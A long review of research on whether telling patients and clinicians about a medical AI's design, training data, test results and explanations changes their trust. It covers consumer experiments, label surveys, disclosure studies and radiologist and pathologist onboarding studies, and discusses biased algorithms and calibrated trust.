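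The mole diagram has this problem. An inaccurate skin-cancer app could carry the same diagram as an accurate one, so a patient who trusts the accurate app because of the diagram trusts it for a bad reason. The diagram may also fit the app poorly, because a program that learns from images finds its own patterns, which need not match the four features that doctors name. Starke and Ienca warn that explanations can serve as cover for poorly trained models. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar complaint from Babic and colleagues, who say that explanations of single outputs give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better.

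Validation results are harder to misuse in this way, since a bad tool would produce bad results. They can still mislead if developers test on convenient patients, or quote sensitivity without saying how rare the disease is. So more information does not guarantee better judgement. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may offer little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

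Some groups have particular reason to mistrust medical AI. Starke and Ienca give the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that developers trained a diagnostic AI only on other populations. That patient is right to doubt its diagnosis, and a model card that described the training data honestly would strengthen the doubt.

The best-known real case is software that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. As Sagona and colleagues recount, its developers used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients even when they are sicker, the software gave them the same risk scores as healthier white patients and steered help away from them. A one-sentence account of the algorithm would not have revealed that it was predicting the wrong thing, but a card stating that it predicted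 cost might have alerted a reader who knew about the gap in spending.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, writing about the case in *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism* (2019), rejected the idea that Black patients' lack of trust was the problem and blamed "a lack of trustworthiness on the part of the medical industry". De Proost and Pozzi (2024) build on this in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*. They argue that most efforts to make AI more transparent assume that the people and institutions behind it are trustworthy and that the public has failed to notice. Asking why Black patients do not trust medical AI then treats the patients as the problem to correct and leaves the hospital unexamined.

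De Proost and Pozzi draw on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of distrust. Hawley held that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it. A person without that belief is only declining to rely on them, as one might with an old dishwasher. De Proost and Pozzi extend this account from people to institutions, which Hawley did not do. On their reading, a patient who distrusts a hospital's AI thinks the hospital owes every patient fair care and doubts that it will provide it. That patient may already know plenty about software. A diagram of the algorithm does not address the doubt, but evidence that the hospital checks its tools for bias and withdraws those that fail might.

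The financial interests of a tool's owner can give patients similar grounds for doubt. Sagona and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which the families of two patients who died allege that the insurer UnitedHealthcare used a faulty AI tool to deny elderly people care they needed. Even an accurate tool can work against patients if its owner uses it mainly to save money, so a patient may reasonably want to know who chose the tool and why.

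*Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers not only explain their systems to communities with bad past experiences, but also listen to their concerns and use what they hear in building and governing the systems. This involvement is meant to change the tool as well as people's opinion of it.

Mistrust can also do harm. Starke and Ienca accept that a patient who wrongly distrusts an accurate tool loses a useful diagnosis, and the simulations that Cabitza and colleagues pooled suggest that clinicians reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. People who defend reasonable mistrust therefore aim for calibrated trust, which will mean more trust in some tools and less in others. An international panel of experts similarly agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) that only warranted trust should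 be promoted. But most patients, and many doctors, cannot judge a tool's quality for themselves. Starke and Ienca suggest that they may rely on a regulator's approval, though its reliability depends on how well the regulator tests the tool.

### Where the views come apart

Four questions divide these positions:

1. **Does exposure raise trust?** Cadario and colleagues expect even a brief description to do so. Those who think trust follows results and trusted people expect little from a description, and more from test results or a doctor's endorsement.
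2. **Does exposure improve discrimination?** Clinicians who ask about training data hope that it will help them spot the patients for whom a tool is likely to be wrong. A general feeling of understanding gives them no such help, and neither does a single accuracy figure.
3. **Does exposure help people reject poor tools?** It should if they see validation results and can interpret them. If they see only a plausible account of the method, Starke and Ienca's argument suggests that they will accept poor tools more readily.
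4. **Who should do the examining?** Cadario and colleagues address patients directly. London and De Proost and Pozzi look more to regulators and institutions. Jelena Malinina of the European Consumer Organisation told the European Parliament that patients should have a right to explanations, but she doubted that patients and doctors could carry the whole burden of understanding AI. According to Science|Business, she proposed intermediaries who understand the technology and could help both.

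## How patients respond to explanations and labels

The easiest of these questions to test on patients is whether learning how a medical AI is designed raises their trust in it. Researchers show different people different descriptions of an AI, then ask how much they trust it and whether they would use it. Most of these experiments take place online and involve a hypothetical illness. Short explanations of how the AI works and favourable facts about its quality usually raise trust. Unfavourable facts about the training data have had little effect, and some kinds of detail put people off.

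### A diagram of the method

Cadario and colleagues base their argument about black boxes on five experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, people read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), wrote out how they thought the dermatologist or algorithm would examine the scans, and then rated their understanding again.

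People who read about the dermatologist rated their understanding at 5.08 on average before trying to describe the doctor's method and 4.52 afterwards. For the algorithm, the ratings were 3.99 and 3.83, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Writing the description seems to have shown people that they knew less about the doctor's method than they had thought, while few had claimed to know much about the algorithm. The exercise narrowed the gap between doctor and algorithm, but people still felt they understood the doctor better. The Psychologist describes similar experiments in which the gap sometimes disappeared.

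Two further experiments tested a remedy, a single diagram that some participants saw and others did not. One was the diagram of the four mole features. The other showed the algorithm comparing the mole with a library of harmless moles and a library of cancerous ones, then sorting it into a low-risk or high-risk group. Participants rated their understanding and how likely they would be to use a service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm. These are the average scores out of 7:

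| | Doctor, no diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: felt understanding | 5.31 | 4.20 | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: willingness to use | 5.18 | 4.61 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| Other experiment: felt understanding | 5.20 | 4.50 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| Other experiment: willingness to use | 5.73 | 4.66 | 6.07 | 5.49 |

In both experiments, the diagram raised participants' sense that they understood the algorithm by about a point and a half, and they became more willing to use it. Willingness to use the doctors also rose slightly. The diagram eliminated the preference for the doctor in one experiment but only halved it in the other, even though participants by then felt they understood the two almost equally well. So something besides the feeling of not understanding was holding those participants back. It may have been a worry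 that a diagram doesn't address, such as who is responsible for a mistake. The researchers also found that an explanation helped outside the laboratory, in a test with Google advertisements.

The participants learned nothing about how good the algorithm was. The 5.71 rating measures how well people felt they understood it, not whether they could predict its errors. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people who believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. They also found that this feeling can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A "How this works" link in a skin-cancer app might therefore raise trust among patients who never open it.

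### Which facts about a tool matter to patients

A label can give patients facts about quality that a diagram of the method leaves out. The largest test of how patients respond to such facts is *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,000 US adults conducted in December 2024. Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth would photograph it and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Six times, each respondent saw two versions of the visit side by side, chose one, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

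The researchers randomly combined six attributes of the visits: what the patient learned about the training data, how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), certification from the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital group) or certification from the local hospital. This let them work out how much each attribute changed the chance that someone would pick a visit, averaged over the others.

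| What respondents learned | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing the visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 |
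| Training data represent the US population | No information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |
| Training data are disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information | No detectable change |

Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Performance mattered most, which supports the view that trust depends on results. It also means patients can tell good tools from bad ones if someone credible judges the tools for them. Real labels can seldom include such a clear judgment. The developers of the Dutch nodule model could report its sensitivity and specificity, but patients can't tell from those figures whether the model is better than a specialist.

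The most troubling result in the table is that respondents who learned that the training data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy were no less likely to choose the visit, or to trust its diagnosis, than respondents who learned nothing about the data. Women's preferences did not differ significantly from men's, so the result does not simply reflect the views of the people whom such data serve well. Perhaps people already assume the data are biased when nobody describes them. Respondents may also have felt that an AI described as better than specialists was safe, whatever data it was trained on.

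Developers gained about 12 points by disclosing that their training data were representative, but lost nothing by disclosing that the data were skewed. Starke and Ienca's patient from an ethnic minority would be right to doubt a tool trained on skewed data, but the average respondent did not react that way. On this evidence, requiring developers to tell patients about poor training data would do little to steer patients away from those tools.

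Official approval could also make up for poor performance. The effects of the three approvals add up to 30 points, almost as much as the gain from replacing an AI that is worse than a general practitioner with one that beats specialists. Bracic and colleagues could not test whether a tool with all three approvals would gain the full 30 points.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The labels included eight kinds of information that patients in the team's earlier interviews had named as influencing their trust. In the new study, 340 US patients each compared 16 pairs of labels, choosing from each pair the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use.

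| Information on the label | Change in chance of trusting (points) | Change in chance of using (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, against no mention | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy, against low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| The patient's own clinician checks the results, against no mention | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, against no mention | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, against opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
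| Endorsement by medical experts, against no mention | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation, against internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety checks, against reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The safety-check result could easily be chance. External validation made only a small difference to these patients' trust, less than an endorsement did, even though whether a tool has passed a test on patients from other hospitals is among the most useful things to know about it. Regulatory approval affected their trust most, although it does not guarantee thorough testing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that patients rely on signals that mean something to them personally, and that the wording of every label, with phrases such as "tested and evaluated", may have implied that the basic protections were in place.

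The design of the labels probably contributed as well. Four of the eight items compared giving information with giving none, but the safety item compared two reassuring promises, to audit the device regularly or to fix problems as they come up. A result near zero on that item means that patients did not care which promise they got. It doesn't show how they would respond to a device with no safety checks.

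In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time, which is closer to how they would encounter a real device. Approval raised the odds that they would use the device by 73% and lowered the odds that they would seek a second opinion by 37%. How safe it is for patients to seek fewer second opinions depends on how well the device was tested for approval. High accuracy raised the odds of trusting the device's results by 48%. A statement of the benefit over usual care, which had made a 14-point difference when patients compared labels, had no significant effect on trust or on intention to use the device.

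Labels also affected some patients more than others. Learning that the device was highly accurate raised trust by 22 points among people who read health information easily and by 11 points among those who struggled with it. More than three-quarters of the sample had a university degree, so the general public may respond less than these averages suggest. Patients aged 55 or over responded most to the promise that their own clinician would check the results.

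Germans asked about AI in a municipal hospital also put accuracy ahead of openness. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes an experiment in which 3,030 people read about a diagnostic AI and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Support was about 1.5 points higher for an AI that was wrong less often than doctors than for one that was wrong more often. It was 0.86 points higher when doctors could trace the AI's decisions and someone monitored it constantly than when doctors could not trace them and nobody monitored it. Traceability and monitoring always changed together, so either could explain the 0.86-point difference. People might reasonably accept an AI that nobody can trace if someone checks its results.

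### When more detail puts patients off

More detail sometimes lowers acceptance. Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 84 of 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use after basic information about the technology. Only 57 (55.3%) agreed when given details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Patients received these details together, so it is unclear which of them lowered agreement, and none was about how accurate the notes were.

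Twenty-seven fewer patients agreed once they had the details, which suggests that many of the original agreements depended on not knowing them. If the purpose of transparency is calibrated trust, this fall may be the right result, though it would count as a failure if the aim were to get patients to accept the software.

Explaining a single output can also reduce trust. Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in healthcare*, showed 98 UK adults scripted replies that appeared to come from ChatGPT. In half of the scenarios ChatGPT diagnosed an illness from a patient's symptoms, and in the other half it commented on a doctor's diagnosis. Each reply gave reasons, only a level of confidence ("81% sure"), or neither. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, average trust was 2.66 out of 5 with reasons and 2.85 with no explanation. When it commented on a doctor's diagnosis, average trust was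 higher with reasons (3.14) than with no explanation (2.75).

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should match explanations to the role an AI plays. People may welcome an AI's reasons when it supports their doctor but be suspicious of them when it replaces the doctor. However, the diagnoses with reasons were always diabetes and pregnancy, and those without were always chickenpox and eczema, so participants may have been reacting to the illness or to the quality of the particular reply. The reasons were also thin. For diabetes, the reply said little more than that the symptoms pointed to diabetes and that high blood sugar can cause them. The participants were mostly young women, averaging 25 years old. The study gives good reason not to assume that explanations always raise trust, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other illnesses. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported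 a larger study of skin diagnosis, with doctors and lay people, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

### Telling patients that their doctor uses AI

Hospitals often treat transparency with patients as telling them that AI played a part in their care. Patients learn nothing from this about how the system was designed, built or tested, and it usually lowers their trust.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering seeing a doctor of average experience. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that the doctor never used AI such as ChatGPT, used it moderately or used it extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to see the doctor was 0.50 with no mention of AI, 0.63 when the doctor never used it, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with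 extensive use. Trust in the doctor also fell. The pattern was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties.

Using ChatGPT as the example probably made the fall steeper, because a patient might reasonably think less of a doctor who consulted a general-purpose chatbot than of one who used software built and tested for reading scans. But other experiments have found that AI involvement lowers people's ratings even when no product is named. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, than when they thought it came from a doctor alone.

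In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, the same three researchers showed 1,276 US adults mock advertisements for a family doctor (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025). According to Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows*, respondents thought less of doctors who mentioned AI, even if the doctors used it only for administration. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, an experiment with 1,030 people, found that doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than those who said they never did. The penalty was larger among younger participants.

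In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, by contrast, participants generally said that their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a sign of keeping up to date. They said they trusted their doctors because of years of personal contact. The doctors in the experiments were strangers whom participants had no other reason to trust, so a single line about AI had a great deal of influence. People in a focus group may also judge doctors more generously than they would when choosing one.

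Experiments on disclosure and experiments on labels use different comparisons. Chen and Cui compared a doctor who uses AI with one who does not. Every visit in the survey by Bracic and colleagues involved AI, so their 32.5 points for an excellent AI cannot show whether patients would prefer that visit to an ordinary one without AI. A hospital that started telling patients about its nodule tool might lose some trust by mentioning the AI and regain some with a good label, but none of these experiments measured both steps. Cadario and colleagues came closest because they included a doctor for comparison. Their diagram removed the preference for the doctor in one experiment and halved it in the other.

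Most Americans want to know when AI is part of their care, so a fall in trust is a weak reason not to tell them. But telling patients only that AI was used gives them a reason for doubt and no way to judge whether the doubt is justified.

### Does knowing about AI help?

If mistrust came mainly from not understanding AI, people who know more about it should trust it more. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers measure knowledge in very different ways.

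The survey by Nong and Platt found no reliable link between knowledge of AI and trust, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It tested knowledge with one question, whether AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. People who answered correctly had 1.25 times the odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.7. Health literacy was not linked to trust either.

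Chen and Cui asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI. Those who claimed to know more had a wider gap between their trust in doctors who don't use AI and their trust in doctors who do. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and a result at least this strong would turn up about 8 times in 100 if knowledge made no difference (P = .08). Researchers usually look for fewer than 5 in 100. Chen and Cui suggest that some of the people who claimed to know more understood AI's real limits and that others were overconfident. People who often used AI had a narrower gap, and the evidence for this was much stronger (P < .001), although frequent users also tended to claim more knowledge.

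Hospital patients who call themselves AI experts show the opposite pattern. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 77.3% of the 211 self-described experts had much or very much confidence that AI would improve health care, against 48.5% of all patients who answered. Learning about AI may not have made them confident, because people who like a technology are more likely to study it or work with it. The same objection applies to frequent users in Chen and Cui's sample. All three studies compare people who already differed in knowledge, and none involved teaching participants about AI, so they are weak evidence on what a leaflet or a course would do.

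### What hypothetical choices can show

Choice experiments are good at showing which facts matter most to people. If researchers simply ask patients whether data privacy, safety checks and accuracy are important, most will say yes to everything. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Bracic said that the advantage of such a study is that it records choices and not just what people call important "in the abstract". Patients interviewed by Zhu and colleagues named eight kinds of information, but when other people had to choose between labels, some of the eight had little effect on their choices. Because the information is randomly assigned, differences in people's choices come from the information itself and not from the sort of person who seeks it out.

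The effect sizes are harder to generalize to a clinic. Every respondent saw the facts on a screen and had little else to go on, whereas patients rarely receive information about a tool's training data or performance, and may not read it when they do. Respondents also had no reason to doubt that a label was true, while a real patient might wonder who wrote it. Someone with a frightening diagnosis or a trusted doctor in the room may decide for different reasons than someone choosing between two imaginary visits about a rash.

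Zhu and colleagues defend the method on ethical grounds. Testing the effect of accuracy on real patients would have meant putting different accuracy figures on the same device, and some patients would have made decisions about their care based on false information. That is a good reason not to vary the figures, but a hospital could still give some patients a true label and others its usual leaflet, then record how many accept the tool, how many ask questions and how many want a second opinion.

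What people do does not always match what they say about accuracy. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a study by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider and 26% for one by an AI. Most participants preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. In contrast, Bracic's respondents, all of whose visits already included AI, gave more weight to performance than to the presence of a clinician.

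None of these experiments followed patients beyond the decision to use a tool. Respondents chose a visit or a smartwatch but never received a diagnosis, so the experiments don't show whether reading a good label would make patients quicker or slower to question a wrong result.

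## How clinicians respond to tutorials, briefings and a part in development

Patients in those experiments encountered an AI once, on a screen, and never learned whether it was right. By contrast, a radiologist with a new nodule tool will use it most days and eventually catch some of its mistakes. Hospitals can also tell clinicians far more about a tool than fits on a label, by giving them a tutorial or briefing or by involving them in its development. The evidence on the effects of these approaches comes mostly from interviews and small surveys, though one small experiment comes close to testing them.

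### What clinicians say they want

Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "subjective point-of-view".

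That last request makes sense because pathologists grade cancers differently. When they ask a colleague for a second opinion, they take into account how that colleague's standards compare with their own. An AI learns its standards from the people who labelled its training data, so a pathologist who knows that strict graders labelled the data can allow for the AI being strict too. Much of this information would fit on a model card.

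Doctors and nurses in acute care also say that understanding how AI works matters to them. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

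The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks because the respondents were volunteers predicting their own reactions. Nobody showed them how a particular tool worked and then measured their trust. Also, "how AI generates its outputs" could mean either the general method or the reasons for a single answer. In follow-up interviews, 11 clinicians compared mock alerts, and seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. The link leads to evidence that the advice works, which is closer to a test result than to an account of the algorithm.

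The interviews also suggest that the way a hospital presents the information matters. Several clinicians remembered earlier systems arriving with little or no explanation. Most disliked online courses and slides and preferred to learn from a trained colleague on the ward. Among the 22 who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, and 12 named lack of trust.

Some clinicians want evidence of how well an AI tool performs, including in their own patients. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist said of AI that "it needs to prove that it works safely in our patients". In Northern Ireland, clinicians and members of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* wanted clear, readily available information about a tool's performance.

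A British survey gave 133 radiologists and neurologists heat maps from an AI that sorts brain scans into normal and abnormal, along with information on its performance, training and validation. According to Health Imaging's *Clinicians want AI to show its work*, they were more likely to trust the AI when they had information that explained its decisions, especially a heat map. But an explanation that reassures clinicians in a survey may lower their trust when they work with it on real scans, depending on what it reveals.

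### A tutorial tested on radiologists

Researchers still know little about how best to introduce clinical AI to people without technical training, as Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) note in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of a tutorial. Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals, three of them still in training, assessed lung nodules on CT scans in a simulation. Their AI was trained to estimate cancer risk on data from the National Lung Screening Trial, as was the Dutch model that did worse on ordinary hospital patients.

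Every radiologist began with a tutorial on what the tool could do and where it tended to go wrong. Three example scans showed obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the tool had missed. Half of the radiologists also answered four questions and received feedback.

Each radiologist then assessed seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Half saw only the advice, and the others also saw an explanation listing each nodule's diameter, solidity, edge and location. The two tutorials and two displays made a 2×2 design with five radiologists in each group.

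The researchers measured the radiologists' knowledge and trust before the tutorial, after it and after the seven scans. The knowledge test had 11 questions about the tool's abilities and limits. The trust questionnaire had 12 statements, such as "This model is trustworthy", which the radiologists rated from 1 to 5.

Knowledge scores rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 after the tutorial. The version with questions worked no better than the version without, and using the tool on seven scans produced no further measurable gain. Trust in the whole group did not change significantly at any point. But among the ten radiologists who saw explanations, trust fell between the end of the tutorial and the end of the scans (P = .02), while it did not change significantly among those who saw only the advice.

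Trust probably fell because the explanations exposed an inconsistency. Some radiologists noticed that the tool gave different predictions for nodules with the same listed size and shape, and they could not see why. Ewals and colleagues think the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model's performance may have been inconsistent.

However, two expert radiologists had written the feature lists that served as explanations, and the participants believed that the AI had produced them. The model worked from the scan, so two nodules with matching lists could still differ in ways that affected its prediction. An accurate tool with the same lists might have lost trust too. Ewals and colleagues point out that many real explanations share this weakness, because a separate method produces them after the prediction and may not capture why the model made it.

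The flat trust scores are hard to interpret. The researchers planned their sample of 20 people to detect a difference in trust of two and a half standard deviations, which is larger than the average difference in height between men and women, so they could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall. Trust could also have become better calibrated without changing the average, if the tutorial made overconfident radiologists more cautious and sceptical ones more willing to rely on the AI.

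The rise in knowledge is more convincing, but all 20 radiologists took a tutorial, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice.

The radiologists also recorded their assessments and their confidence before and after seeing the AI's advice. This is how their answers changed over the 140 assessments (20 radiologists with seven scans each):

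| Part of the assessment | Assessments changed | Main direction of change | Assessments in which confidence changed | Of those, confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | 23 added nodules | 82 | 75 |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | 24 raised it | 50 | 42 |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | 8 made it earlier | 28 | 22 |

Radiologists' follow-up advice matched the clinical guideline in 94 assessments before they saw the AI's advice and in 100 afterwards. Seven changes corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations detectably affected how often radiologists changed their assessments.

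The advice mostly made radiologists more suspicious of nodules. Every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, so the study could hardly have shown any harm from this. Among ordinary hospital patients, whose nodules are nearly all harmless, the same suspicion could lead to many unnecessary scans. Radiologists also became more confident far more often than they changed their answers. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them a sense of safety whether or not they agreed with it.

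Several of the researchers worked for Philips, which sells medical imaging equipment, and a Philips committee gave ethics approval, though the paper lists no conflicts of interest. A manufacturer would not want to find a fall in trust, so any bias is more likely to affect the paper's strong endorsement of tutorials.

Afterwards the radiologists asked for more information about how the developers had trained and validated the model, including which data they had used and how they had decided on the right answers. The tutorial had taught them where the tool tends to fail but little about how the developers built and tested it. The study is therefore good evidence that a short tutorial can teach radiologists a tool's limits, but weak evidence on how information about a tool's design affects trust.

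### Turning test results into advice

The Google team behind the 2019 interviews later wrote the kind of introduction that the pathologists had asked for. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a slide deck for 20 pathologists who would use the prostate cancer tool. It covered the training data, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled them, the tool's strengths and weaknesses, and ways to use it. The 20 pathologists also received a short summary in each of the study's eight weeks.

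The team found that standard test results were not enough for the pathologists, who did not know what to do with precision and recall (positive predictive value and sensitivity). One reason was that they did not know their own error rates, so they could not tell when the tool was likely to do better than they would.

The team compared the model with general pathologists for each grade of cancer. The model's clearest advantage was in separating grade group 1, the least aggressive, from grade group 2. The team therefore used the slides to advise pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it chose group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high. In feedback after the study, pathologists singled out this advice as the most useful part of the material.

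In the two-tool example, a general rise in acceptance helped only with the good tool. The slides instead encouraged acceptance in the cases where the tool outperformed the typical pathologist. Preparing the slides took extra work because the developers had to measure the doctors' mistakes as well as the model's.

Cai and colleagues also warn users about errors that no pathologist would make. The model might label one half of a single gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, because it matches visual patterns without accounting for how tissue grows. A pathologist who sees this without warning may doubt everything else the tool produces, even if it is usually right. A warning might also have helped the Dutch radiologists, who lost trust after noticing an inconsistency that nobody had prepared them for.

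The 20 pathologists agreed more often with specialists, worked faster and felt more confident when they used the AI. But all of them had seen the slides, and the study compared their work with and without the AI, so it cannot show how much the slides contributed. The evidence that the slides were useful comes from feedback collected by the people who wrote them.

### Attitudes that clinicians bring with them

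Clinicians may have largely made up their minds about AI before they see any information about a tool. Frank, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Existing Attitudes Toward AI as a Predictor of Clinician Trust*, measured the general attitudes to AI of 220 clinicians, trainees and students, then gave them six written cases to diagnose. Participants could update their diagnoses after an AI offered help. The study randomly varied whether that help came with no further information, a numerical confidence score, or a written explanation and a citation.

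People who began with a better opinion of AI trusted the tool more (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The confidence scores and explanations had no detectable effect on trust and did not weaken its link with earlier attitudes. Frank and colleagues conclude that hospitals that want clinicians to adopt AI may do better to address attitudes directly than to rely on display features.

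That conclusion goes further than the results. A correlation of 0.33 means that prior attitudes account for only about 11% of the variation in trust. The researchers also did not try to change anyone's attitude, so the experiment cannot show that doing so would raise trust. And a trust questionnaire cannot show whether the explanations helped people reject wrong advice.

The experiment also provides little evidence about exposure to design, because both kinds of help concerned single outputs and nobody learned what data the developers had used or how the tool had performed in tests. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a confidence score can't replace validation results. Research on explanations is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies in medical imaging, of which four linked explanations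 to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear.

Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people working in radiation oncology, mostly doctors and medical physicists. Trust in AI rose with how much time people thought it saved (r = 0.57), how clear they were about its intended use (0.54) and how well they thought they understood its development (0.51). Sohn and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that trust comes from useful experience and not technical understanding.

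The study's own figures don't support that reading, because the three correlations are too close to tell apart. The comparison between users and non-users also counts against it. People who already used AI reported greater time savings but no higher trust, although there were only 12 non-users. All of the ratings came from the same people at the same time, so someone enthusiastic about AI may have rated everything highly. As with the patients' ratings of the mole diagram, nobody checked whether the respondents really understood.

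The type of AI matters too. Of the 68 respondents who used AI, 60 used it to draw outlines around organs and tumours on scans before radiotherapy. A doctor can check an outline by looking at it, but nobody can check a cancer risk score until the patient's outcome is known. Doctors may therefore learn much more about the quality of outlining software by using it than they would by using a nodule tool.

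### Briefings and experience of use

Interviews with people who have worked with a tool show how test results combine with other reasons for trust. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, including the one who felt reassured after a briefing on sensitivity. An AI at the clinic sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a normal result before a radiologist had read the scan, and radiologists read the abnormal scans first.

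The clinic had set a low threshold so that the tool would miss few abnormal scans. In local testing its sensitivity was 93.2% and its specificity 71.7%. But, as with the nodule tool, a doctor cannot judge from those two figures how far to trust a single result. The negative predictive value, the share of normal results that are correct, was 91.3% in the same tests, so roughly one in eleven scans that the tool passed as normal was abnormal.

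Test figures can also differ from what happens in the clinic. Together, the test figures imply that about half of the test scans were abnormal and that the tool would flag about 61% of such a mix. In ordinary use it flagged 70% of 587 scans. The clinic may have had a higher share of abnormal scans, or the tool may have raised more false alarms. Several doctors suspected false alarms and said the tool tended to "overcall" problems.

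The doctors' trust in the tool matched its accuracy fairly well. Many were willing to send a patient home after a normal result but preferred to wait for the radiologist after an abnormal one. In testing, 91% of the normal results were correct, against about 77% of the abnormal ones. It is unclear from the interviews whether the doctors learned to make this distinction from the briefing or from seeing the tool's results next to the radiologists' reports.

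The doctors were also reassured that a radiologist still read every scan, usually by the next day, and could have a patient called back. Some trusted the tool because the institution had approved it and would have put safeguards in place, and others because colleagues had described cases in which it had caught something serious. They valued a trial period in which they could watch the tool's results while radiologists reported as usual. These doctors were partly trusting the people and checks around the tool, so they might stop trusting it if the clinic removed the radiologists.

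Some doctors wanted to know why the clinic needed the tool. One wanted someone to explain its purpose "instead of just telling us" that AI was probably the future. Others saw the problem it was meant to solve because they had worried about urgent scans waiting hours for a report. A briefing that covers only accuracy would leave out the tool's purpose, which is one of Lee and See's three kinds of information.

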